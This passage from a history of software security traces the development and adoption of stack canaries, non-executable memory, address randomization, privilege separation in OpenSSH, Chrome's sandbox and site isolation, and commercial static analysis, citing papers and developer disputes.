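Microsoft controlled its own compiler, so it did not have to persuade outside maintainers. Its Visual C++ .NET compiler included a canary option called /GS. Cowan dates /GS to 2003 in his retrospective, but Wagle and Cowan cite a mailing-list discussion of it from February 2002, so it was public by then. That put Microsoft about four years ahead of standard GCC.

It is unclear whether Microsoft copied the idea. When Wagle and Cowan examined the compiler's output in early 2003, they found that /GS treated the return address exactly as StackGuard's 1999 XOR canary had, and that it also placed the canary where it would protect the frame pointer. Cowan, who had joined Microsoft by the time of his retrospective, reported that people who were there said they had invented it independently. He headed the slide "uh … Concurrent Innovation" and advised inventors to patent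 their work. The close match and the published StackGuard paper make copying plausible, but two groups defending against the same attack could also have arrived at the same small change.

### Choosing which functions to protect

GCC's basic option, `-fstack-protector`, adds a canary only to functions with a character array of at least 8 bytes. Several Linux distributions lowered the limit to 4 bytes because the 8-byte limit left out functions that needed protection. `-fstack-protector-all` protects every function but uses more stack space and slows programs measurably.

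Cook (2014), in *-fstack-protector-strong*, gave an example that the basic option misses. A program has a structure of two integers and copies 64 bytes into one of them. There is no character array, so the function gets no canary, and the overflow reaches the return address. Google's Chrome OS team had used `-fstack-protector-all` to cover such cases. To regain some speed, Han Shen of that team wrote `-fstack-protector-strong`, which protects a function if it does any of the following:

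- has a local array of any type or length, including one inside a structure
- passes on the address of a local variable, in an assignment or to another function
- uses a local variable that the programmer has assigned to a register

Cook measured the effect on the Linux 3.14 kernel, which has 36,110 functions in its standard configuration.

| Option | Functions with a canary | Share of functions | Growth in code |
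|---|---|---|---|
| `-fstack-protector` | 1,015 | 2.81% | 0.33% |
| `-fstack-protector-strong` | 7,401 | 20.5% | 2.2 to 2.4% |

Cook gave the larger growth figure as 2.24%, and Edge (2014), in *"Strong" stack protection for GCC*, gave it as 2.4%. Cook's byte counts imply about 2.3%. By any of these figures, the new option protected about seven times as many functions with about seven times as much extra code, so each canary took up about as much space as before. The gain came from leaving out functions where an overflow was unlikely to start. Cowan and colleagues had made a similar suggestion in 1998, but Wagle and Cowan later argued against skipping any function, because every exemption depends on a guess about how attackers will behave.

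GCC 4.9 included the strong option in 2014, and Cook expected Ubuntu's compiler to apply it by default. The kernel still defaulted to no canaries, as Edge noted, so each distribution had to choose its own setting.

### Canaries compared with shadow stacks

Newer processors support shadow stacks, which keep a second copy of each return address in protected memory. In *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?*, Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues (2025) asked whether this makes canaries redundant. They ran thousands of small test programs with known overflows, compiled with GCC and Clang, another widely used compiler. The extended version (Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of tests in which each defense detected the overflow.

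| Compiler and build | Canaries, strong option | Shadow stack alone |
|---|---|---|
| GCC, unoptimized | 2,991 | 2,349 |
| Clang, unoptimized | 4,182 | 2,073 |
| GCC, optimized | 899 | 1,102 |
| Clang, optimized | 1,880 | 2,069 |

Canaries caught more overflows than the shadow stack only in unoptimized builds. In optimized builds, which companies normally ship, the shadow stack did slightly better. Optimization lowered every detection rate, partly because the compiler removed some of the faulty code as unnecessary. The tests are also artificial and cover only overflows that run continuously upward through memory. A shadow stack can also catch other changes to a return address, including those made by an attacker who has learned the canary or skipped over it.

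Much of the canaries' advantage came from the order of variables. Depuydt and colleagues modified Clang to place arrays next to the return address, as it does when canaries are enabled, but to leave out the canaries. With this layout, the shadow stack caught far more overflows than ordinary canaries, even in optimized programs. Its average overhead was at most 1.6% on their two sets of speed tests, compared with 0.3 to 0.6% for canaries with the strong option.

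## Non-executable memory and address randomization, 2000 to 2017

Stack canaries came from a university laboratory, but DEP and ASLR in their modern form came from PaX, a Linux kernel patch by one or more developers who sign as the PaX Team. PaX made data pages non-executable in 2000 and began to randomize addresses in 2001. That year Brad Spengler started grsecurity, a larger set of kernel security patches that includes PaX. In the forum thread *If grsecurity is so great, why isn't the patches it does included*, a member of the project called the work a hobby rather than a living.

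An earlier Linux patch by a developer known as Solar Designer had made only the stack non-executable. According to *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004), Solar Designer also came up with return-to-libc, the form of code reuse that calls an existing library function. PaX therefore combined non-executable data pages with random addresses, which make existing code harder to find.

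### Emulating non-executable pages

The 32-bit Intel-type processors of 2000 could make a page of memory read-only but not non-executable, so a program could execute any page it could read. PaX got around this with a method called PAGEEXEC. A processor looks up the addresses a program uses in tables that the kernel maintains, and it keeps recent results in a cache called a TLB. Since the Pentium, Intel processors have had one TLB for instructions and another for data. The PaX Team's design document explains how the kernel can use this separation:

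1. The kernel marks every data page as off limits to ordinary programs.
2. When a program touches such a page, the processor finds no cached result, consults the tables, sees the mark and hands control to the kernel.
3. The kernel compares the address the program wanted with the address of the current instruction. If they are equal, the processor was trying to execute the page, and the kernel ends the program.
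4. If they differ, the program was only reading or writing. The kernel lifts the mark, reads from the page so that the processor stores the result in the data TLB, and restores the mark.

The program can then read and write the page at full speed. It still can't execute the page, because the instruction TLB has no entry for it. The method slows programs down because the data TLB is small. Each time the processor discards an entry to make room, the next access to that entry's page goes through the kernel again.

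A later PaX method, SEGMEXEC, avoids these detours. According to the PaX Team, the kernel divides a program's 3 GB of address space into a lower half for data and an upper half for code. Suppose an attacker has put instructions in a buffer at 1.2 GB. The program can read the buffer there, but when the processor tries to execute the instructions, the hardware adds 1.5 GB to the address and fetches from 2.7 GB. The kernel has placed nothing there, so the attempt fails. Genuine code appears in both halves because programs sometimes read their own code as data.

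In 2003 Ingo Molnar of Red Hat released a simpler alternative called Exec Shield, which sets a single limit in memory and stops the processor from executing anything above it. LWN, a news site about Linux development, described it as a hack around the missing hardware feature. The table compares these methods with the NX bit, a per-page "no execute" setting that AMD added to its processors in 2003 and Intel added in 2004.

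| Method | What prevents execution of data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| PAGEEXEC | Data pages never enter the instruction TLB | Frequent detours through the kernel in some programs |
| SEGMEXEC | Data has no copy in the code half | Halves the address space |
| Exec Shield | Data lies above the limit | Data below the limit stays executable |
| NX bit | The processor checks the page's setting | Requires a newer processor |

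Shacham and colleagues wrote in 2004 that emulating non-executable memory significantly slowed programs. But Ubuntu Wiki's *PaXvExecShield* reports an overhead of only about 0.7% for SEGMEXEC, so their description fits PAGEEXEC better. The NX bit made the overhead negligible.

### The odds of guessing an address

The protection ASLR provides depends on how many possible positions an attacker has to guess among. The PaX Team's document on randomization describes a design that divides a program's memory into three areas and shifts each by its own random amount when the program starts. On 32-bit Intel-type processors, the main program and the area that holds the libraries each have 16 random bits, and the stack has 24. The libraries can start only at the beginning of a 4 KB page, so their 65,536 possible positions spread over 256 MB. The stack moves in steps of 16 bytes, so it has many more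 possible positions within a range of the same size.

When an attacker must guess N bits, a wrong guess usually crashes the program. If the program restarts with a new layout each time, the attacker's chance of success within x attempts is `1 − (1 − 1/2^N)^x`. If it restarts with the old layout, the attacker can rule out each failed guess, and the chance is `x / 2^N`. For 16 bits and 16,384 attempts, the chance is 22% with new layouts and 25% with the old one.

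Many servers handle each connection in a copy of one original process, so every copy has the same memory layout. Shacham and colleagues attacked such a server, Apache, after adding an overflow of a 64-byte buffer to it. Each attempt replaced a return address with a guess at the location of `usleep()`, a library function that makes a program wait. After a wrong guess, the copy crashed and Apache started another. After a correct guess, the connection hung for 16 seconds. The attacker then knew where the whole library was and could call `system()` to run any command. The attack took 216 seconds on average over ten trials, with a range of 29 to 810.

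An attack on 16 bits needs 32,768 guesses on average, so the attack made about 150 guesses per second. The table uses this rate to estimate times for other layouts.

| Random bits | Average number of guesses | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 16, as in PaX for libraries | 32,768 | 216 seconds (measured) |
| 20, the most Shacham and colleagues thought possible on 32-bit systems | 524,288 | 58 minutes |
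| 40, their minimum for 64-bit systems | 550 billion | 115 years |

Choosing a new layout after every crash only doubles the average number of guesses, which is equivalent to adding one bit.

The conditions favored the attacker. The two machines shared a fast local network, Apache could run 150 copies at once, and a pointer on the stack meant the attacker didn't have to guess the stack's 24 bits. Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit systems, randomization like that in PaX slowed worms only slightly. That conclusion is reasonable for servers that restart automatically, but it understates the protection for a program such as a document viewer. If a wrong guess crashes the viewer and the user doesn't open the file again, the attacker gets only one attempt, with a 1 in 65,536 chance of success.

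The PaX Team had recommended combining ASLR with a monitor that reacts to crashes, which PaX didn't include. Shacham and colleagues objected that an administrator could hardly diagnose the attack within 216 seconds. If the monitor shut down the server instead, anyone able to crash it could take a business offline. They cited an estimate that Amazon lost $180,000 per hour of downtime.

On 64-bit systems guessing became impractical, so attackers turned to other methods, including two that the PaX document had described as possible. One was to fill memory with copies of the payload until almost any guess hit one, though covering the full range would take 256 MB. Attackers later did this in browsers, where a script on a web page can fill the memory. The other was to use bugs that only disclose memory, which the document warned might help defeat ASLR. Few people then considered such bugs serious.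 Szekeres and colleagues listed six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that defeated both DEP and ASLR with information leaks. A common technique was to overwrite the recorded length of a piece of text in a script, which let the script read far past the end of the text.

### How Linux adopted weaker versions

OpenBSD adopted these defenses quickly. In 2003, a year after turning on ProPolice, it added non-executable data pages, called W^X, and it also randomized addresses. The PaX Team's homepage lists OpenBSD among the systems with PaX features.

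The main version of Linux, called the mainline or upstream kernel, adopted address randomization later and began with less of it. In January 2005, Arjan van de Ven of Red Hat proposed patches to randomize the positions of the stack and the libraries. LWN's *Address space randomization in 2.6* called the reception on the mailing lists "surprisingly hostile". Some critics wanted more randomness. John Moser, for example, argued for randomizing the stack's position within a 256 MB range, as PaX did. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over what enters the mainline kernel, answered in *Patch 4/6 randomize the stack pointer* (2005) that this was unacceptable for many users because 32-bit machines had too little address space to spare.

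Databases were the main difficulty. Oracle and DB2 requested 2 GB or more in a single block, and a badly placed library could split the free space. Moser asked how much good randomization was worth compared with keeping Oracle working. Rik van Riel, another kernel developer, replied that distributions had to avoid breaking such programs (quoted in Moser 2005). Torvalds preferred small steps for the same reason. He argued that vendors lose money when a customer's program fails, and that small changes make it easier to find the cause (quoted in van de Ven 2005).

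Linux had ASLR on by default from mid-2005, but for compatibility it randomized the stack over only 8 MB and the libraries over only 1 MB. According to a 2006 message on the kernel mailing list, *2.6.16.16 Parameter-controlled mmap/stack randomization*, Oracle and Torvalds's mail program both failed with 256 MB. But 1 MB holds only 256 pages, so the libraries had 256 possible positions instead of 65,536. An attacker would find them after 128 guesses on average, in less than a second at the rate of the Apache attack.

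PaX itself stayed outside the mainline kernel. When a user asked about merging it, Torvalds (2009) replied in *Grsecurity is about to be discontinued, unless* that the patches mixed sensible changes with invasive ones. He considered the emulation of the NX bit unmaintainable and irrelevant in the long run, and complained that the PaX Team would not separate out the parts that suited a general-purpose kernel. Other people had separated out some of those parts, and Linux had merged much of their work.

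Torvalds was right about emulation, since processors with the NX bit were already common by 2009. But that argument didn't apply to the many PaX features that protected the kernel itself. According to the project member in the forum thread, those features were absent from the mainline kernel because the PaX Team had never tried to get its code accepted, which would have taken too much effort for a free-time project. In the mailing-list thread *Use Linux for its security*, a kernel developer put more blame on Spengler for being unwilling to make the changes to generality and speed that reviewers requested.

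### The Kernel Self Protection Project and the end of public patches

In November 2015 the Washington Post published an article about Linux security. In grsecurity's *When Posturing Meets Reality*, Spengler called the article "very fair" but regretted that it mostly left out PaX's influence on other operating systems and on processors. *Kernel Self Protection Project* (Cook, 2015), published the same day as the article, announced an effort to bring defenses into the mainline kernel, most of them from PaX and grsecurity. Kees Cook worked on Chrome OS security at Google. The Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative was ready to fund specific tasks.

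Cook's suggested starting points included two PaX features. PAX_USERCOPY checks that a copy between the kernel and a program stays within one kernel object. PAX_REFCOUNT protects the counters that track how many references to an object exist. Without it, an attacker can push a counter past its maximum so that it returns to zero and the kernel frees an object that is still in use. Firmware Security's *The Linux kernel’s self-protection project* (2015) reproduces the project's description, which attributes the absence of such protections from the mainline kernel to "social, cultural, and technical reasons."

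*The status of kernel hardening* (Corbet, 2016) reported that by late 2016 the kernel's build system could use GCC plugins, which several PaX features needed. The kernel developer in *Use Linux for its security* credited the new project's willingness to split up the work and reduce the effect on speed and compatibility.

On April 26, 2017, grsecurity and PaX stopped releasing patches to the public, though paying customers kept their access. grsecurity's *Passing the Baton* (2017) said the aim was to let newcomers experiment and to concentrate on defenses against data-only attacks. It also criticized the Linux community for investing too little in security for two decades. Arch Linux ended its official support the next day (Micay, 2017, *End of official PaX and grsecurity support in Arch Linux*). Krause (2017), a grsecurity user, wrote that many users had been left in the dark. Cook (2017),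 in *It looks like there will be no more public versions of PaX*, regretted the loss and wrote that separate versions of a project can disappear at any time, which made it urgent to move their features into the mainline kernel.

The two sides argued openly that June, after researchers had shown how to make a program's stack run into other memory. When someone asked how grsecurity handled the problem, Torvalds (2017), in *mm*, called its patches "pure garbage" and said its developers didn't care what they broke. Spengler asked for technical details, and Torvalds (2017), in *More CONFIG_VMAP_STACK vulnerabilities, refcount_t UAF, and an ignored Secure Boot bypass*, replied that the patches were not split up and that rewriting a feature took less work than extracting it from them.

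Spengler (2017) replied in the same thread that Torvalds was paid full-time for his work and the grsecurity developers were not. He said they wrote patches for their users, and splitting up the patches saved those users no time. He had once split up patches for a paying client, with comments on every line. By his account, nearly two years of the Kernel Self Protection Project had given grsecurity nothing in return except an incomplete fix for one typing error. He also called the mainline version of PAX_USERCOPY "watered down".

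Despite the insults, they agreed that the patches needed a lot of extra work before Linux could merge them, but they disagreed about who should do it. GCC had faced much the same problem with ProPolice until Red Hat paid a developer to rewrite it. Another Red Hat employee got ASLR into mainline Linux, and more of the PaX features followed once Google and other companies assigned people to them. Spengler's complaint about weakened versions is harder to judge, because a weaker version that broke fewer programs could protect far more machines.

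### DEP and ASLR in Windows

Microsoft introduced DEP in August 2004 with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, during the security drive that followed the worms of 2001 to 2003. According to the PaX homepage, DEP was four years late and relied on special processor support. Windows didn't emulate the NX bit on machines that lacked it.

DEP had four settings:

- OptIn protected the main parts of Windows and any program that requested protection.
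- OptOut protected every program except those on a list of exceptions.
- AlwaysOn allowed no exceptions.
- AlwaysOff disabled DEP.

Windows XP used OptIn by default, so most programs from other companies initially remained unprotected. Some would have crashed under DEP, especially those that generated machine code while running. Windows Server 2003 used OptOut from its first service pack. Microsoft made DEP mandatory for 64-bit programs, which was easier because developers had to recompile them anyway.

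Microsoft then added ASLR to Windows Vista, which it finished in late 2006. Vista randomized its own components, but it moved another company's program or library only if the developer had marked the file as movable. If a program loaded even one unmarked library, that library stayed at a predictable address and could contain all the gadgets an attacker needed. Microsoft's later development tools marked files for both DEP and ASLR by default. From Windows 8, released in 2012, a program could also require Windows to move unmarked libraries.

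### Position-independent executables

Linux had a similar gap in the main program. Traditional Linux programs contain fixed addresses for their own functions and data, so the kernel has to load them at the position the compiler assumed. In the PaX Team's example, a small program always starts at the hexadecimal address 08048000, even when its libraries move. A position-independent executable (PIE) solves this by calculating its addresses relative to where the kernel loaded it.

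This calculation takes extra work on 32-bit Intel-type processors because an instruction can't refer to data by its distance from the instruction itself. The program must first find its own address, which it usually keeps in one of only eight general registers, leaving fewer for other work. Szekeres and colleagues put the average overhead at 10% and reported in 2013 that most Linux programs were not PIEs for this reason. On most distributions, the main program therefore remained at a fixed address.

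The 64-bit processors removed most of the overhead, because they have sixteen general registers and can address data relative to the current instruction. OpenBSD made PIE the default on most processor types in 2013. Fedora followed in 2015, Ubuntu in 2016 for 64-bit Intel-type machines, and Debian in 2017. The move to 64 bits also helped ASLR by providing enough address space to make guessing impractical.

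*Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLRS Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems* (Marco Gisbert, 2016) lists several flaws that full randomization could still have. One allowed an attack called Offset2lib to bypass ASLR on 64-bit Linux in less than a second. Linux had loaded PIEs right next to their libraries, so one leaked address from the program revealed the position of both. Another flaw removed 87.5% of the possible positions on some AMD processors, a loss of three bits of randomness.

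### New hardware without these defenses

These defaults belong to particular operating systems and compilers, so new kinds of processor don't get them automatically. Many small embedded processors can't translate addresses, which rules out randomization of the kind PaX used. A more recent case is processing-in-memory, which puts small processors inside memory modules so that less data moves to the main processor. UPMEM sells such modules, and their processors run ordinary C programs.

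Tegge, Fang and Jones (2026), in *PIMROP*, reported that these processors had neither ASLR nor W^X. They added an overflow to a program and attacked it on UPMEM's simulator. The standard library that every UPMEM program includes contained 517 usable gadgets, all at known addresses, and one fixed input disclosed a secret value in all 10 runs. Randomizing the code's starting position would help only a little, because the code memory holds at most 4,096 instructions and so allows no more than 12 bits of randomness.

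Canaries failed too. UPMEM's compiler accepted the option to add them, but the standard library lacked the parts needed to build a protected program. When Tegge and colleagues supplied those parts, the canary caught none of 10 attacks. UPMEM's stack grows toward higher addresses, the opposite of the usual direction, and the compiler had put the canary on the wrong side of the buffer. When placed on the correct side, the canary stopped the original attack. However, its value was a constant that anyone could read from the program file, and an attack that wrote back the same value succeeded every time.

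Existing UPMEM software isn't necessarily open to the attack. Tegge and colleagues checked all 48 places where 16 benchmark programs copy data in the vulnerable way, and every copy had a safe length. But this safety depends on programmers getting each length right. A bounds check stopped the attack and added only two instructions to the test program. When Tegge and colleagues tried to have the compiler insert such checks automatically, it added none to the 12 benchmark programs they tested, because it couldn't determine the buffers' sizes.

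## Privilege separation, browser sandboxes and site isolation, 2002 to 2021

Privilege separation, unlike canaries, DEP and ASLR, requires developers to change a program's structure. They must split it into several processes, so that an attacker who takes over the one that handles outside data gains few privileges. This is far more work than recompiling, and most programs still don't use privilege separation. The exceptions include OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, and all the major web browsers.

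### The monitor and the child in OpenSSH

An OpenSSH server needs the privileges of the superuser, the Unix account that can do anything, to check passwords, open terminals and act as whichever user logs in. Originally the process that handled network traffic had these privileges, so one exploitable error could give an attacker control of the whole machine. In March 2002 Provos, in *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety*, announced a version that split this work between two processes. He called it a little project that had distracted him from his dissertation proposal.

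Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, explained how the new version handles a login:

1. For each connection, the server starts a process called the monitor, which keeps superuser privileges. The monitor starts a child process to handle all the network traffic.
2. The child gives up its privileges. It switches to an otherwise unused account and makes an empty directory the root of its file system, so it can't open or create files.
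3. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request. For example, the server has to prove its identity with a digital signature. The child sends the data to sign, and the monitor returns the signature without revealing the private key.
4. The monitor checks whether the request is allowed at that moment. At first the child can request only the parameters for an encryption key and the signature, once each. Next it can submit a user name, and only then a password. If it sends any other request, the monitor shuts down.
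5. If the password is correct, the child hands its encryption keys and other working data to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new child that has the privileges of the logged-in user and no others.

An attacker who takes over the first child can't read any files and can't skip the password check, which the monitor performs. The attacker can still open network connections from the machine or look for errors in the monitor or the kernel.

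The last step was the hardest to program. OpenSSH's compression library, zlib, relies on all the data it has already processed, so the new child process could not restart compression from scratch. Provos and colleagues wrote a memory manager that kept this data in memory that both processes could reach.

Even so, they changed only about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines, or 2%, and added about 3,000. Afterward, 67.7% of the code, including libraries, ran without special privileges. Assuming that errors are spread evenly through the code, they estimated that about two thirds of future errors would not give an attacker extra privileges. The new design would also have contained all five recent flaws they discussed. One was in the zlib library, so auditing OpenSSH's own code could not have found it.

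In tests, privilege separation barely slowed OpenSSH. With compression off, a login took 0.774 seconds with privilege separation and 0.767 seconds without it, and sending a 10 MB file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. Both differences are smaller than the measurement error. OpenSSH later enabled privilege separation by default and then made it mandatory. Within OpenSSH, it had reached the fifth stage of adoption, where nobody can turn a defense off.

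### Chromium's browser process and renderers

A browser runs code from every site its user visits. In 2008 Firefox and Safari each ran as a single process with the user's full privileges, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in either could read the user's files and install software. On Windows Vista, Internet Explorer 7 could stop an attacker from writing to files but not from reading them.

Google released Chrome that year with a different design. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008), Barth, Jackson and Reis compared it to privilege separation in OpenSSH. A browser process manages the network, files, cookies, passwords and windows. Separate sandboxed processes called renderers, roughly one per tab, interpret pages, run their scripts and return finished images. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explained that page rendering and scripts were two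 of the most common targets for attacks on browsers.

On Windows, the sandbox relied on existing operating system features. Windows checks a process's security token before letting the process open a file or similar object, and Chromium gave renderers a token that failed almost every check. To upload a file, the user picked it in a dialog that the browser process displayed, and the renderer got permission to upload only that file. The browser process also avoided interpreting risky data itself. When it downloaded a site's icon, it sent the file to a renderer for decoding and got back a plain bitmap.

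To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues examined the 129 vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008. They worked out which part of Chromium each would have been in.

| | All vulnerabilities | Those that let an attacker run any code |
|---|---|---|
| In the renderer | 87 (67.4%) | 38 (70.4%) |
| In the browser process | 33 | 11 |
| Unclassified | 9 | 5 |
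| Total | 129 | 54 |

The sandbox was expected to contain the 38 serious flaws in the renderer. More sandboxing would have added little, because 8 of the 11 serious flaws in the browser process came from poorly checked inputs to operations that a browser has to perform. The 70% figure is a forecast based on bugs in other browsers, and it assumes that attackers don't escape the sandbox.

Several academic browsers separated pages more strictly, but websites stopped working properly in them. Barth and colleagues described four.

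| Design | How it separated pages | What it broke or complicated |
|---|---|---|
| SubOS (2001) | Isolated pages with different addresses from each other | Sites that rely on the usual rules for sharing between pages |
| DarpaBrowser (2002) | Let the renderer open only addresses that appeared as links | Sites that use scripts to move between pages |
| Tahoma (2006) | Ran each site in a virtual machine, with a list of addresses from the site's owner | File uploads and communication between sites |
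| OP (2008) | Ran each page in its own process and split the browser into many modules | Uploads, downloads and scripts that work across frames, all of which Gmail used |

Chromium's designers decided that existing websites had to work without changes. Their browser passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and they visited the 500 most popular sites by hand to fix any problems. They accepted weaker protection to keep sites working. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges, because they relied on access to files, cameras and microphones. The design also did not protect sites from each other, so an attacker who took over one renderer could get the cookies and saved passwords for every site.

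### One process for each site

Site isolation closes most of this gap by giving each site its own renderers. Suppose `attacker.com` embeds a page from `my-bank.com` in a frame. Previously, both pages ran in the same renderer, and only checks inside that renderer kept them apart. With site isolation, the bank's page runs in a different renderer. The browser process keeps track of which site each renderer belongs to and refuses a renderer's requests for another site's cookies or passwords.

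*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google built site isolation for Chrome. About 350 contributors worked on it over five years, adding or changing some 450,000 lines in 9,000 files. The project began as a defense against renderer bugs, but became more urgent in 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that lets a script read other data in its own process without any browser bug.

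Site isolation took so long mainly because the code for displaying pages assumed that all of a page's frames were in one process. Almost every feature that dealt with a whole page had to change, including printing, screen reader support and text search. To search a page, for instance, the browser process now has to collect results from several renderers without revealing to one site whether another contains the word.

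Site isolation also had to avoid breaking existing websites. Pages may load scripts and images from other sites, but a renderer should not receive another site's private data. Servers often mislabel files, so Chrome would block 20% of responses if it relied on the labels alone. It also checks the beginning of the file, which reduces the share blocked to less than 1%. Similarly, Google isolated whole sites such as `example.com` rather than each subdomain, because up to 13.4% of page loads use a feature that lets subdomains of one site work together.

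Reis and colleagues measured the costs on users' own Windows machines in October 2018, by comparing equal groups with and without site isolation.

| Measure | Without | With | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 | About 40% |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB | 12% |
| Time until a page's first content appears, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms | 2% |
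| The same when going back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms | 28% |

Overall, site isolation increased memory use by 9 to 13% and slowed page loading by at most 2.25%. Memory overhead had been much higher in tests with a single open page, reaching 89% for a page that needed ten processes. Real users have several tabs open, so an embedded page can often share a process with another page from the same site. To limit the slowdown, Chrome starts new processes while it waits for the network and keeps a spare one ready. Going back or forward slowed down more because those pages often load from the browser's cache, so there is no network delay during which Chrome can do the extra work.

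The memory overhead is close to the 10% at which industry usually rejects a defense, although that limit applies mostly to running time. Google accepted the overhead because the new attacks were severe and because the alternative, changing the JavaScript compiler to block some Spectre attacks, slowed certain programs by up to 15%. Chrome could drop these compiler changes where site isolation was on.

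Google turned on site isolation in stages. It first separated web pages from browser extensions, which affected only about 1% of page loads, and then let companies choose particular sites to isolate. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome 67 isolated all sites on desktop computers by default. On Android, Chrome 77 isolated only sites that users log in to, because phones have less memory and fewer active pages that could share a process.

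Firefox adopted site isolation more than three years after Chrome. Work on the feature, called Project Fission, began in April 2018, according to The Hacker News (2021). Before Fission, Firefox distributed all sites among eight shared processes, so a bank's site and an attacker's could end up in the same one. Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021) called the change a "massive multi-year project". Mozilla announced site isolation for all users of Firefox 95 on December 7, 2021 (*Firefox Release Notes*, 2021).

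### Why these redesigns succeeded

In each case, one group could change the code on both sides of the split. For OpenSSH, the group was a very small team. Site isolation needed hundreds of people, although 20 of them made 72% of the changes. So the group's authority over the whole program seems to matter more than its size. Chromium's plug-ins support this explanation, because they belonged to other companies and were the part that Chromium left outside the sandbox.

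The browser makers also avoided asking anyone else to rewrite anything. The academic browsers fit this explanation, since they offered stronger separation but broke websites. However, they also lacked a company to turn a prototype into a product, so the comparison isn't clean. Chrome had Google, which employed some of the researchers, including Barth and Jackson, who worked on Chromium. Reis (2019) recounted in *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre* that he joined the Chrome team in 2008, a year before completing his doctorate, and later became technical lead for site isolation. The bounds-checking tools for C never had a comparable route into a product.

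Automatic updates helped too. Reis, Barth and Pizano pointed out in *Browser Security* (2009) that many people keep using an old browser after its maker has fixed a flaw. Chrome updates itself, so Google could test site isolation on a small share of users, fix what broke and then turn it on for the rest. OpenSSH adopted privilege separation without this advantage, so automatic updates probably made adoption faster and safer but were not essential.

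### Desktop programs that stayed unsandboxed

Makers of ordinary desktop programs also usually control their own code, and many can update it automatically, but most of these programs don't run in a sandbox. Those conditions are therefore not enough to make a company adopt sandboxing.

In 2011, Apple offered other developers a simple sandbox for Mac programs. Since June 2012, it has required the sandbox for programs in its Mac App Store, but not for those from other sources. *State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, 2019) checked 8,366 free programs from the store and 4,672 from MacUpdate, an independent download site. More than 94% of the store's programs used the sandbox, compared with less than 11% of MacUpdate's.

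Apple's rule doesn't explain the whole difference, because some programs can't work under it and have to be sold elsewhere. iMore's *The Mac App Store and the trouble with sandboxing* cites programs that use plug-ins, as well as audio recorders that alter parts of the operating system. The 89% figure also overstates how many programs are unprotected, because Blochberger and colleagues counted only Apple's standard sandbox. *Sandboxing on macOS* explains that many large programs outside the store use custom restrictions instead.

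A sandbox can also lose much of its value as a program gains exceptions to it. The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026) describes how a program that starts with no outside access may need one permission after another, for example to use the camera. A browser has the same problem, but its makers can build a narrow interface such as the upload dialog. They also have a stronger reason to do so, because a browser constantly runs code from strangers. Many desktop developers seem to have adopted the sandbox only because Apple required it for apps in its store.

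Splitting a program into parts, as OpenSSH did, is rarer still. Kilpatrick (2003), in *Privman*, offered a library to make this easier for other Unix programs. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Software Compartmentalization*, found at most 56 split programs among 1,520 widely installed ones in Debian, a version of Linux. They grouped the split programs they studied into 13 classes, and academics or security professionals wrote the programs in 8 of these classes. More of the programs were split after they were written than were designed that way, so old code did not make splitting impossible.

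But developers had split nearly all of these programs by hand, usually into only two or three parts, and had to maintain checks on the messages between the parts. OpenSSH, Firefox and Chrome have all had flaws in those checks. The slowdown from splitting programs had also been an obstacle. In the 1990s Microsoft separated the graphics code from the rest of the Windows NT kernel, then reversed this in version 4.0 because the separation made the system too slow. Most of the split programs appeared after computers became faster in the 2000s, and hardware compartments such as those in CHERI could reduce the slowdown further.

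## Commercial static analysis and fuzzing, 1988 to 2026

Canaries, address randomization and sandboxes limit the harm from flaws that remain in a finished program. Developers can also look for flaws before release. Static analysis examines source code without running it and warns of possible errors. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs and records which ones make it fail. Static analysis can cover code that no test reaches, but many of its warnings are false positives, and developers who see too many of these stop reading the warnings. Fuzzing produces very few false positives, because every report comes with an input that made the program crash or hang.

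### A correct warning and a false one

Suppose a static analyzer warns of a use-after-free at the two marked lines:

```c
void report(char *name, int closed) {
    if (closed)
        free(name);
    puts(name);              /* warning 1 */
}

void report_open(char *name, int closed) {
    if (closed)
        free(name);
    if (!closed)
        puts(name);          /* warning 2 */
}
```

If `closed` is true, both functions free the memory that holds a name. Both use `puts` to print the name. Warning 1 is correct because `report` prints the name even after freeing that memory. Warning 2 is false because `report_open` prints the name only if `closed` is false, when it hasn't freed the memory.

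An analyzer makes this mistake if it treats the two `if` statements as independent. It then follows four paths through `report_open`, including one where `closed` is true at the first test and false at the second, which can't happen. A better analyzer tracks `closed` and discards this path. But in a large program the two tests may be in different files and depend on data that arrives only when the program runs. No analyzer can always work out which paths are possible, so an analyzer's makers must choose whether it warns in doubtful cases and raises more false alarms, or stays silent and misses more flaws.

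### Coverity and its customers

Coverity began selling a static analyzer in 2002, after its founders had developed the method as academics. By the end of 2009 it had about 700 customers, with more than a billion lines of code between them. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), the founders' account of what they learned, reports that people ignored the tool when more than 30% of its warnings were false. The company therefore aimed for less than 20% in its established checks, and usually chose fewer false alarms over finding more bugs when it couldn't have both. The first few warnings mattered most, because customers tended to dismiss the whole product if about three in a row were false.

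Customers also rejected correct warnings. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element past the end of an array. Another thought a program could safely use freed memory as long as it had not requested more memory since. Once people distrusted the tool, they were quicker to label a complicated warning as false, which reduced their trust further. Because of this cycle, the founders stopped expecting better technology to eliminate false positives.

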